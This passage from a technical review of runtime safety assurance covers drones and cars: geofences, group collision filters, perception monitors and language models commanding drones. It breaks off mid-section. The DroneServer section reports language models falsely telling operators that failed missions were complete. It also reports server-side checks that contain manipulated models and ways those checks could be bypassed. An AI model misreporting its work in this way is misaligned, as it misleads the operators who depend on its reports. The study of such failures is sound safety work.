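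US rules still make routine flights beyond the pilot's sight difficult. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver under the existing rule, Part 107. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025 and sent the final version for White House review in July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed its 7 December deadline and that the review was still under way the next day. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover third-party service providers, such as companies that coordinate drone flight plans.

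The most disputed provision concerns right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions, including near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. I find AOPA's position stronger on safety grounds, because a pilot will struggle to yield to a drone too small to see until the last seconds. But AOPA's approach would require drones to carry radar, cameras or other sensors. The final text was not public when the FAA submitted it for review (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the provision may have changed.

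In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 requires drone flights in the lowest-risk category to stay within the pilot's sight. To fly further, operators usually need permission from a national authority, based on a risk assessment. Regulation 2021/664 lets countries designate *U-space* airspace, where a service provider checks drones' flight plans against each other before authorising them. Crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control must make their position electronically visible in U-space, which partly avoids the American dispute. The European standards body EUROCAE has published an assessment of whether ACAS sXu could work in the EU, including in U-space, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes industry position report on ACAS sXu standard*.

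### Enforcing a geofence

A geofence can keep a drone inside an area or out of one, but the drone must start braking well before it reaches the fence. A drone that approaches at 15 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m to stop. It also keeps moving while the system reacts. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) measured a delay of 1.033 seconds, which adds 15.5 m. Almost all of that delay arose because the satellite receiver updated only once a second. The position error was below 2 m, so the drone must start braking 55 m from the fence. Ten updates a second would reduce this to about 42 m.

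Wind can matter more than either delay or position error. A 5 m/s tailwind raises the drone's ground speed to 20 m/s, which moves the braking point back from 55 m to 89 m, even if the drone brakes just as hard.

The same project enforces its fence from the ground by jamming the drone's radio link, so it doesn't have to rely on the drone's own software. However, that software still determines what the drone does when it loses the link, and a drone that flies straight home might cross the fence on the way.

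Some designs plan for small breaches. In *DesCert* (2022), a drone that crosses its fence, or comes too close to it, has five seconds to get back inside a margin. If it fails, it lands and reports where it is. A reported breach may also be false. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitored aircraft that appeared to cross its fence briefly several times, possibly only because its position estimate was wrong. A monitor that relies on the same estimate cannot distinguish a real breach from an estimation error.

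A harder problem arises when the fence blocks the only way to avoid a collision. Slagel and colleagues proved a rule for a drone that meets another head-on and escapes sideways. If both fly at up to 10 m/s, must stay 10 m apart and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², a monitor that checks every half second must act when they are 60 m apart. After moving 10 m sideways, the drone is travelling sideways at 10 m/s and needs another 10 m to stop, so it needs at least 20 m of free space beside it. Slagel and colleagues suggest the manoeuvre for deliveries between tall buildings, where that space may not exist, but their model includes no walls or fences.

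*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) puts both limits into a single filter. Such a filter can at least detect a conflict between them, whereas two separate filters might keep overriding each other. The engineer still has to decide in advance which limit to relax if they conflict. Crossing a fence by a few metres is usually better than hitting another aircraft, so a fence should have some spare room behind it.

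### When safe pairs make an unsafe group

Many filters for groups check each pair of vehicles separately, which can miss conflicts among three vehicles. Suppose three drones share a narrow corridor, must stay 10 m apart, and can each accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². The middle drone hovers while the others approach from both sides at 6 m/s, each 15 m away, so each has 5 m to spare. If an outer drone brakes while the middle drone backs away, they need only 4.5 m to avoid coming too close, so both pairs pass the check. The two outer drones also pass as a pair, since they need 18 m and have 20 m. But the middle drone cannot back away from both at once. At least one outer drone will therefore need at least 9 m, so at least two of the three drones must come too close.

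*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such states exist for three robots moving in a plane. Even under the assumption of weaker brakes, a large enough group can get into one of these states. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) also warns that the set of permitted commands can become empty as the number of drones grows.

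Black-Box Simplex plans for the whole group at once, so a single module needs every vehicle's plan. The computation also grows with the number of pairs, from three pairs for three drones to 190 for twenty. *Decentralized Safe Path Following for Multiple Quadrotors on Intersecting Paths* (2026) instead divides the required correction within each pair, giving each quadrotor a share so that the two shares add up to one.

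Shared collision avoidance fails if one drone does not respond. In the corridor, two drones approaching each other, each at 6 m/s, need 18 m to spare if both brake, but 36 m if only one responds. If their radio link fails when they have 20 m left, neither can avoid the other alone. An engineer who cannot rule out lost links or failed drones must therefore use the 36 m distance from the start.

A filter that relies on onboard sensors needs no radio link. In Horaira (2026), *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, each simulated drone draws a line halfway between itself and every nearby drone, then stays on its own side with a margin for its size and for disturbances. Horaira proved that drones cannot collide as long as each has a permitted position to move to, which a drone in a dense jam may not have. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs. The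 simulated drones can change direction instantly, so the result doesn't account for the stopping distances that cause the trouble in the corridor. Their controller follows hand-designed rules, with parameters tuned by a search program.

### Learned controllers behind a filter

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a neural network that keeps delivery drones apart by telling them to slow down, hold their speed or speed up. About 65 drones flew in each simulated episode. Their satellite-based position readings could be wrong by up to 60 m in each direction, and the simulation used the errors that best hid an approaching conflict.

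Zongo and Wei compared two filters that both assumed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the measurements. The action filter used a control barrier function to replace the network's unsafe commands. The observation filter gave the network this worst-case situation as its input and did not change its commands. The table shows how often drones came within 100 m of each other, which the study counts as a near mid-air collision.

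| Position error, as a share of the maximum | Per episode, no filter | Per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The observation filter reduced the rate from 0.24 to 0.02, averaged over all error levels. When the positions were accurate, results were worse with the filter, probably because the network reacted to conflicts that did not exist. The action filter brought no measurable improvement, even at the most cautious setting, where it overrode up to 100% of commands. At moderate settings it changed relatively few.

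Zongo and Wei argue that the network had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that a filter with a one-second forecast disrupted this. They add that only the action filter has a formal guarantee. The observation filter's safety depends on how the network responds. But the action filter's guarantee depends on a forecast that assumes the other drone keeps its speed, while in the simulation every drone adjusts its own. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this action filter than against action filters in general.

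Wu and colleagues trained a network to steer drones and ground robots through a simulated warehouse, among walking people who ignored them. The network broke a distance limit in every episode without a filter and in 11% to 65% of episodes with one, depending on the scenario. The highest filtered rate was in the scenario with 32 robots. The limits include generous distances from people, so most violations were not collisions. When the same filter was used with a simple hand-written controller, the typical worst intrusion was 10% to 17% of the required distance, and every violation occurred after the filter's constraints had contradicted each other.

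A filter for a mixed fleet also needs the correct braking strength for each vehicle. Wu and colleagues tested a heavy drone flying towards a walking person. When the filter used an ordinary drone's braking strength, the heavy drone came too close in 48% of encounters at the most aggressive filter setting, but it never did so when the filter used the correct figure.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tried to remove the filter after training. A network trained with a filter in the usual way collided in 98% of episodes without it. They then trained networks to imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions, which filtered training almost never produces. Using only nearby sensor data, these networks had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three robots. When networks trained with three robots controlled twenty,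 up to 3.3% of episodes with random starting positions ended in a collision. In tests with three or five small quadrotors, 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. Removing the filter saves computing time and communication, but 1,800 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision in about one episode in 600.

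## Guarding against errors in learned perception

The example of the faulty distance sensor showed that a monitor cannot protect the car if its data are wrong. In a real car, these data often come from a neural network, which may miss the obstacle. The monitor then receives data that describe an empty road, and the car in the running example hits the obstacle at 15 m/s or more.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal collisions involving automated driving for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash cushion. In the fourth, it changed its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. These perception failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but a monitor that relied on the same perception would also have missed the danger.

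Safeguards against perception errors can offer deterministic or probabilistic guarantees. A deterministic guarantee always holds if its assumptions do, while a probabilistic one allows failures up to a stated rate.

### A lidar detector with a proof

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex design to perception. A neural network still drives the car, but a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm with no learned parts. If the network misses an obstacle that the car could hit and the algorithm finds it, the car brakes to a stop.

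The safety layer's task is easier than the network's because it doesn't have to distinguish a van from a cow. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath, as with an overhead sign. The measured distance to the obstacle may be too short, but it must not exceed the true distance by more than a known amount.

A rotating lidar has a column of lasers that point at different angles. Starting with the lowest beam, the algorithm computes the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points in a column. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm counts the point as part of an obstacle.

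*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves when the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. If two neighbouring beams hit a vertical obstacle, the slope is 0° on the road, some angle between the last road point and the first obstacle point, and 90° between the two obstacle points. The slope changes twice, by a total of 90°, so at least one change is 45° or more. That is far above the threshold, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle.

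Because the beams fan out, an obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them at a greater distance. A straight line drawn above the exact limit gives a simple rule. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. This rule also limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If it holds its speed v for a delay of δ seconds and then brakes at B, it needs vδ + v²/(2B) metres. Setting this equal to x gives the maximum safe speed:

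v = B(√(δ² + 2x/B) − δ)

The table uses made-up but plausible values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 m, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 6 m/s².

| Obstacle height | Certain detection from | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10 m | 9.3 m/s |
| 1 m | 35 m | 18.8 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 60 m | 25.1 m/s |

At 15 m/s, the car needs 23.25 m to stop, so the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 77 cm high, which excludes a person lying in the road. The delay must also include the time between lidar scans. With two scans a second, the delay could reach 0.8 s, which would lower the safe speed for a 1 m obstacle to 16.2 m/s.

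The guarantee is deterministic but holds only under certain conditions. Every beam that hits something within range must return a signal, which may not happen in fog, dust or rain, or with very reflective or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, about 18 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. With Bansal and colleagues' example lidar, this rules out obstacles closer than 6.7 m, so the car needs other sensors for those. The obstacle must be stationary or moving away, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

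Weather matters most. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, which allows a speed of only 7.9 m/s. In dense fog it would shrink to 75 cm, too short for any beam to reach the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed. The car also has to recognise these conditions and measure the lidar's reduced range, which Perception Simplex leaves to other methods.

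Bansal and colleagues checked the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. After examining these by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to labels that did not fit the object and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, which left no real misses. However, the same objects appear in successive frames, so the test contains far fewer than 7,565 independent cases. The comparison also accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 cm plus 5%. An obstacle measured at 35 m could therefore be only 33.2 m away, which lowers the safe speed from 18.8 to about 18.3 m/s.

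*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the rule to a landing air taxi. The simplified rule guarantees detection when two consecutive lidar points fall on the obstacle. Obstacles thin enough to fit between the beams, such as cables, may go undetected.

### Letting the safety layer use a network's output

The lidar detector has no lane information, so it may stop the car for an obstacle that is near the car's path but not in it. A neural network could supply the lane boundaries, but safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when an exception is acceptable. In its design, the safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away.

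A dependency graph determines which outputs the safety layer may use. It has an arrow from each software function to every function that depends on it. An output is acceptable only if no path of arrows leads from its source to the network's obstacle detector, or from the detector to that source. Lane detection passes this test, but a network that prepares images for the obstacle detector fails because a single fault there could both hide a car from the detector and mislead the safety layer. The rule also excludes functions that use the detector's results, such as a planner, because they would create a feedback loop that the proof doesn't cover.

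Under this condition, a failure of the network's obstacle detector alone still cannot cause a collision. The proof does not cover cases where lane detection fails too. For example, a wrong lane boundary could make an obstacle appear to be in the neighbouring lane, and the car would coast towards it without braking. Bansal and colleagues point out that Perception Simplex offers no guarantee in such cases either, but their formulas give different risks for the two designs. If both functions are faulty and a fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link, the chance of a system failure is 75% without a safety layer, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex.

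Independence in this sense also doesn't rule out a shared cause of failure, because two functions with no path between them can still use the same camera. In the driving tests, lane and obstacle detection both came from one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, so low sun could plausibly disrupt both at once. An engineer would need evidence that the two rarely fail together.

For the tests, Bansal and colleagues made the network ignore a parked obstacle by replaying commands they had recorded on an empty road. Each design drove ten simulated runs in each situation.

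| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information prevented most of the needless stops. The runs that Synergistic Simplex completed took about 15 s, compared with 10.5 s for the network alone, because releasing the throttle slows the car.

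The safety layer can also send the planner the missed obstacle's location, so that the car can steer around it before it has to brake. TransFuser++ cannot accept this information, so the test used another planner in a different simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. No test has yet combined both directions of communication in one vehicle.

### Contracts on perception error

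An engineer can specify how wrong the perception system may be instead of adding a second detector. A *contract* for a component pairs an assumption about its inputs and surroundings with a guarantee about its output. For example, a perception contract might assume dry weather and guarantee that the measured distance is within 1 m of the true distance. The proof of the control rule then needs only this bound, regardless of how the measurement is produced.

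*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that supports such contracts with several kinds of evidence. Its main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a neural network and has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings.

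If two of the three readings are within 1 m of the true distance, the median must be too. Suppose the car in front is 30 m away, the radar reads 29.5 m and the laser 30.8 m. If the camera reads 55 m, the median is 30.8 m, and if it reads 5 m, the median is 29.5 m. In rain, however, the laser and the camera might both be wrong. If they read 48 m and 55 m, the median is 48 m.

An engineer can therefore prove the contract for dry weather and wide vehicles, and save the simulation tests for everything else. Suppose these other conditions make up 20% of driving. If 3,000 random tests of the whole system produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If all 3,000 tests instead cover only the difficult 20%, we can be equally confident that the failure rate there is below 0.1%, which puts the overall rate below 0.02%.

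The result is still probabilistic, even though it contains a proof. It also depends on the sensor makers' guarantees and on the 20% figure, which may be wrong for a car sold in a rainy country. But a developer who retrains the camera network has to repeat only the tests that involve it, whereas a change to a system tested as a whole invalidates all the earlier results.

### Taxiing by camera

A perception error matters only if it affects the vehicle, and some controllers tolerate quite large errors. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies this for an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway, a task similar to the one in the Collins Aerospace demonstration. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline, and a simple controller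 uses these estimates to steer.

Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so a thousand runs would take 50 hours. To save time, the analysis program fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run that is likely to be most informative, often one near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

He and Schumann compared two networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline. The other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. In the closed loop, both steered satisfactorily because the controller compensated for their errors. A network with obvious errors can therefore work well enough as part of the whole system, the reverse of the earlier case in which a network passed every check on its own and still caused a collision.

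A runtime monitor also uses the results to select whichever network did better in the present conditions, and it switches to a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. He and Schumann call the selected network's safety "assured", but this seems too strong, because their evidence comes from simulated runs and a statistical model cannot rule out a dangerous case between those runs. They also found that one set of training images did not cover an aircraft that enters halfway along the runway.

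### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose engineers compare a network's distance estimates with the true distances on 19 test drives and record the largest overestimate in each drive. They take the 18th smallest of these 19 numbers, say 1.4 m. The probability that the largest overestimate on the next drive will exceed 1.4 m is at most 10%.

The reason is clear when the new drive's number is ranked with the 19 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new drive from the others, its number is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. It exceeds the 18th smallest old number only if it lands in 19th or 20th place, a chance of 2 in 20. In general, with n past drives and a permitted error rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest number, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

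The monitor in the running example could subtract this 1.4 m from every measured distance. With a half-second cycle, it would then brake when the obstacle appears to be 30.5 m away instead of 29.1 m. The method requires no knowledge of how the network works, and it gives a valid bound even with few drives. But the error may still exceed the bound in one drive in ten. Reducing this to one in a million would require at least 999,999 test drives.

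The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the drives, including the new one, would not change any probabilities. This fails if the test drives took place in dry weather and the new one is in fog. Suppose fog triples every error. If a third of the dry drives had overestimates above 0.5 m, about a third of the foggy drives will exceed the 1.4 m bound, and the method will not warn the driver. Exchangeability can also fail within a single drive because each video frame resembles the one before it, so the example uses one number per drive.

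### Detecting that a certificate no longer holds

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks for evidence of changed conditions. It monitors a type of barrier certificate for systems with random disturbances, a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set and, on average, does not rise from one step to the next. Unlike with the function h in earlier sections, a larger value of B means more danger. If B meets these requirements, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's starting value. A certificate learned from data may fail the requirements from the start, or stop meeting them when the wind picks up or a motor wears out.

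The monitor tests the certificate by simulating bets against it. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Before each step, it sets a stake λ based on what has happened so far. If B then changes by δ, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 + λδ. With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.04 multiplies the score by 1.2, and a fall of 0.04 multiplies it by 0.8. If the certificate is correct, the score cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set to go off when the score reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run.

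"Anytime-valid" means that this limit covers the whole run, however often the monitor checks. With ordinary tests, the false-alarm rate applies to each test separately, so a monitor that ran 100 independent tests at a 5% rate would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm. The limit applies only to false alarms, not to how many real dangers the monitor catches.

Cao and colleagues tested a monitor on a robot arm controlled by a network that takes camera images and written instructions. They introduced faults such as rotating the network's commands or pushing the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the arm stopped at the monitor's alarm, it left in 19. To get alarms early enough, the researchers used a lower threshold at the start of each run, which raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the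 stricter 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. No run without a fault triggered an alarm. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, too quickly for enough evidence to build up.

### Estimating risk from noisy observations

A monitor may have to estimate a risk that it cannot observe directly. For instance, a landing aircraft has only noisy camera estimates of where the vehicles on the runway are. A *hidden Markov model* describes such a situation with a set of hidden states, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor can use this model and a series of observations to calculate how likely a collision is within the next few steps.

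The probabilities have to come from data, which may be scarce for rare events. If a truck waited beside the runway in ten recordings and never drove onto it, a simple model would put the chance of it doing so at zero. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each probability a range, which narrows as more data arrive. The monitor calculates the highest risk that these ranges allow. If the true probabilities lie within them, its estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations. However, the learning method guarantees correct ranges only as the amount of data approaches infinity, so a range learned from a limited sample may miss the true value.

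In one simulated problem with two robots, a monitor based on a simple model underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the version with ranges almost never did. A conformal monitor was much less accurate on the problems Skurka and colleagues tested. They attribute this to its assumption that the system's motion is not random.

The method depends on choosing the right hidden states. With some variables left out of a simple board-game model, even the cautious monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Large models are also a problem. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method gave estimates far from the ideal ones, and a run on a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

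### Temporal logic over images

The temporal logic in earlier sections needs numbers such as the gap to the car ahead, but a camera-based system may have no such number for "the gripper is holding the cup". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer supplies reference images of the situation, and a basic statement is true when the current image's embedding lies within some distance of a reference image's embedding. Operators such as "always" and "eventually" combine these statements into rules.

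In one example, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object. The reference images show an empty gripper, and the maximum permitted distance from them is 0.409. Over four steps, the measured distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth exceeds this limit, so the monitor reports a violation at that step, when the gripper takes hold of the object.

The choice of threshold determines how many events the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises. Kapoor and colleagues compared a threshold that balances the two errors with one set by conformal prediction, which limits misses. They tested both on a simulated car that had to reach a goal. With the balanced threshold, the monitor detected 83% of the moments when the car was at the goal, and 87% of its reports were correct. With the conformal threshold, the figures were 93% and 79%. For every 100 real events, the monitor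 caught ten more with the conformal threshold, but its false reports doubled from about 12 to 25.

On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor got the order of the steps right in four of five episodes and failed in one where different steps had similar embeddings. Reliance on embeddings is the method's main weakness as a safeguard, because the embedding network is itself a learned component. If that network cannot distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one, no threshold can separate them. Kapoor and colleagues did not test the method on road vehicles.

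### What a false alarm costs

Dangerous perception errors are rare, so even a good monitor may raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a network misses a dangerous obstacle once every 100,000 km. A monitor catches nine out of ten of these misses, but also stops the car needlessly once every 1,000 km. Over a million kilometres, it prevents nine collisions and causes 1,000 needless stops, or about 111 for each collision it prevents. If more than one in 111 of these stops causes an equally serious rear-end crash, the car is safer without the monitor.

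If a statistical alarm slows the car from 15 to 10 m/s instead of triggering full braking, the distance the car needs to react and stop drops from 23.25 m to 11.3 m. With the illustrative lidar values, the deterministic guarantee covers obstacles at least 53 cm high at the lower speed, instead of 77 cm. A false alarm that keeps the car at 10 m/s for ten seconds delays it by about three seconds. It therefore makes sense to let statistical monitors reduce the speed, and to reserve full braking for obstacles that the lidar detector finds in the car's path.

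## Letting a language model command the vehicle

A language model is a neural network, trained mostly on text, that builds its answer from short pieces of words called *tokens*. It can turn an operator's request into commands for a conventional autopilot, such as "take off" or "fly to this point". The autopilot still flies the aircraft, while the language model makes a decision every few seconds. Developers can also build a language model into a car's driving network. The combined network, called a *vision-language-action model*, takes in camera images, writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why, and outputs a path.

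### Why no proof covers the model

The largest controllers that verifiers have proved safe in a closed loop have about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. A language model has billions of parameters, and its input may be video from several cameras or several paragraphs of text.

A language model can also give different commands for the same request on different days, because the software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes. Engineers can switch off the random choice, but a slightly different wording of the request may still change the command.

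A much faster verifier would not solve the problem, because it would still lack a formal definition of a correct answer. Suppose an operator writes "fly to the nearest hospital and come back". The nearest hospital in a straight line may lie behind restricted airspace or have nowhere to land. People can usually agree on a sensible answer, but nobody has a formula that separates correct answers from incorrect ones for every plain-language request.

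*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) argues against trying to prove anything about the model. Some narrow requirements, such as "never fly to a point outside the fence", can be written as formulas. Checking each command against such a formula is far easier than proving that a language model will never issue a bad command.

### DroneServer

Ramos Silva and Burke built DroneServer on this principle. A program on the ground sends the operator's request to a language model, along with descriptions of 98 functions the model may call. The model replies with a function call. The server checks the call and either passes it to the drone's autopilot or refuses it, and the program returns the result to the model. This exchange repeats until the model reports that the mission is finished. Meanwhile, the autopilot stabilises the drone hundreds of times a second.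 The model receives no camera images, and it receives the drone's position only if it requests it.

Every call goes through the same checks in the same order. The server checks who is calling and what that client may do, whether the drone is in a suitable state, how dangerous the command is, and whether the client is sending commands too often. It asks for confirmation of destructive commands. It then applies limits on altitude, speed and coordinates, checks the target against a geofence, and checks any remaining preconditions. If a check fails with an error, the server blocks the call. If its data about the drone are out of date, it refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone home or land it. The checks add about 0.12 milliseconds to a call.

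The design is a form of runtime assurance, but in most cases the server rejects a command without handing control to a fallback. This works for a quadcopter, which can hover while the model generates another command, but not for the car in the running example, which would keep rolling towards the obstacle.

### What happened in 1,037 trials

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, all but 27 of them in simulation. In most trials, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew eight missions on PX4 and on ArduPilot, another widely used autopilot. The researchers judged each trial from flight records that the model could not alter.

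Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of their trials on six routine missions with ArduPilot, and seven did so with PX4. The table shows results from more revealing tests.

| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to a point 50 km away, outside the fence | 110 | Model declined in 48, server refused the command in 62 |
| Take off, hold for about ten seconds and land | 110 | 26 holds within two seconds of the request |
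| Find the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return | 51 | 37 passed |
| Start and supervise a survey flight of over ten minutes, then land | 9 | 3 passed |

No drone left its permitted zone with the fence in place, but with an older server that had no fence, the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials of the same mission. Two small models running on a laptop failed most of the missions, but the server still refused their out-of-bounds commands. A confirmation step that the model itself answered did not restrain a manipulated model, but the limits outside the model's control held in every trial.

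The holds went wrong because a language model has no clock. It can let time pass only by making another call, so a hold lasts for a whole number of calls. A model that needs 3.1 seconds per call can hold for 9.3 or 12.4 seconds, but not for ten. The holds lasted between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and about half ended before eight seconds. When Ramos Silva and Burke counted the hold as part of the mission, the number of models that passed 90% of the routine trials dropped from eight to one on ArduPilot and from seven to three on PX4. A timer in the server would fix the hold times.

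### Failed missions reported as successes

In 62 of the 124 failed trials, the model reported to the operator that the mission was complete. Since 913 trials passed, at most 913 reports of success were true, and at least one in 16 was false.

Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In five cases, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In 23, the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread, usually "success" for a movement command that the autopilot had accepted but not yet carried out. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the claim. One model reported that the mission was complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 m from the launch point.

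A false report can be dangerous even if the flight itself was safe. If an operator releases a drone's reserved airspace because the model reported that the drone had landed, another drone may enter while the first is still flying. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that tracks the mission must also report whether the mission is finished.

The long missions support this division of work. When the server held the whole flight plan, a simple script started a 37.8-minute survey that completed all 19 steps, even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. When a language model supervised a long mission, only three of nine trials passed, up from one before the researchers raised the limits on turns and cost.

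### How far the results go

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote and ran every test themselves, including those meant to defeat the safety checks, which nobody has formally verified. Their testing found several defects, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. They fixed these, but 62 correct refusals are weak evidence of how the checks handle untested inputs. The checks are ordinary code with exact rules, so proving them correct should be feasible and would be more convincing than further trials.

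The pass rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers replaced some failed trials with new attempts after fixing faults or changing limits, but never replaced a successful one. On the other hand, 13 of the failures on PX4 came from a fault in the server, and the model's plan was correct in 11 of them.

The fence is two-dimensional and applies only to commands that pass through the server, so a second ground station could bypass it. The server checks where a command would send the drone but does not account for wind or stopping distance.

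The real flights did not test stopping distances much either. Quadcopters weighing less than 250 g flew 27 scored trials inside netted cages, at no more than 2 m/s, and passed 25. From 2 m/s, a drone that brakes at 3 m/s² stops within 70 cm. A safety pilot also held a radio switch that could cut the motors.

### Delay as a distance

The models took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds for a typical turn. If the car in the running example relied on the slowest model to command braking, at 15 m/s it would travel 46.5 m in the 3.1 seconds before braking started. It would need another 18.75 m to stop, for a total of 65.25 m. If it were accelerating at 2 m/s² during the wait, the total would be 93.6 m.

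Even these distances are too short, because 3.1 seconds is a median and half of that model's turns take longer. A runtime monitor's switching condition must use the longest possible delay, but the delay of a language model reached over a network has no upper limit, so no distance would be provably safe. A faster model would reduce the average delay without setting such a limit. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore give the model no task with a deadline, and they want a stop with a bounded response time at a layer below both the model and the server.

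### Driving models that write down their reasons

A remote model that answers every few seconds is too slow to choose a car's path, so NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) includes a language model small enough to run for every new path. This model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation, such as that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. A second network then uses the images and the explanation to produce a path for about the next six seconds, with a position for every tenth of a second.

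The developers first trained the model to imitate human driving, then to imitate explanations attached to 700,000 video clips. Finally, they rewarded it for explanations that another language model rated highly, for paths that matched the explanation, and for safe, smooth paths.

To find out what the reasoning added, they compared the model with a version that produced only paths. Each model proposed six paths for each difficult recorded scene, and they measured how far the best one was from the human driver's path. The average distance over six seconds was 0.99 m without reasoning and 0.87 m with it, a reduction of about 12%. On more ordinary scenes, the reduction was about 5%.

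They also let both versions drive in 75 difficult simulated situations of 20 seconds each. The share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the uncertainty was two to three percentage points, so this drop may be due to chance. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When they counted only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, this distance hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 km). The reasoning seems to have mainly helped the car stay on the road.

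Writing the explanation takes time. The table shows how different delays would affect the car at 15 m/s, if braking begins as soon as the model has produced a path.

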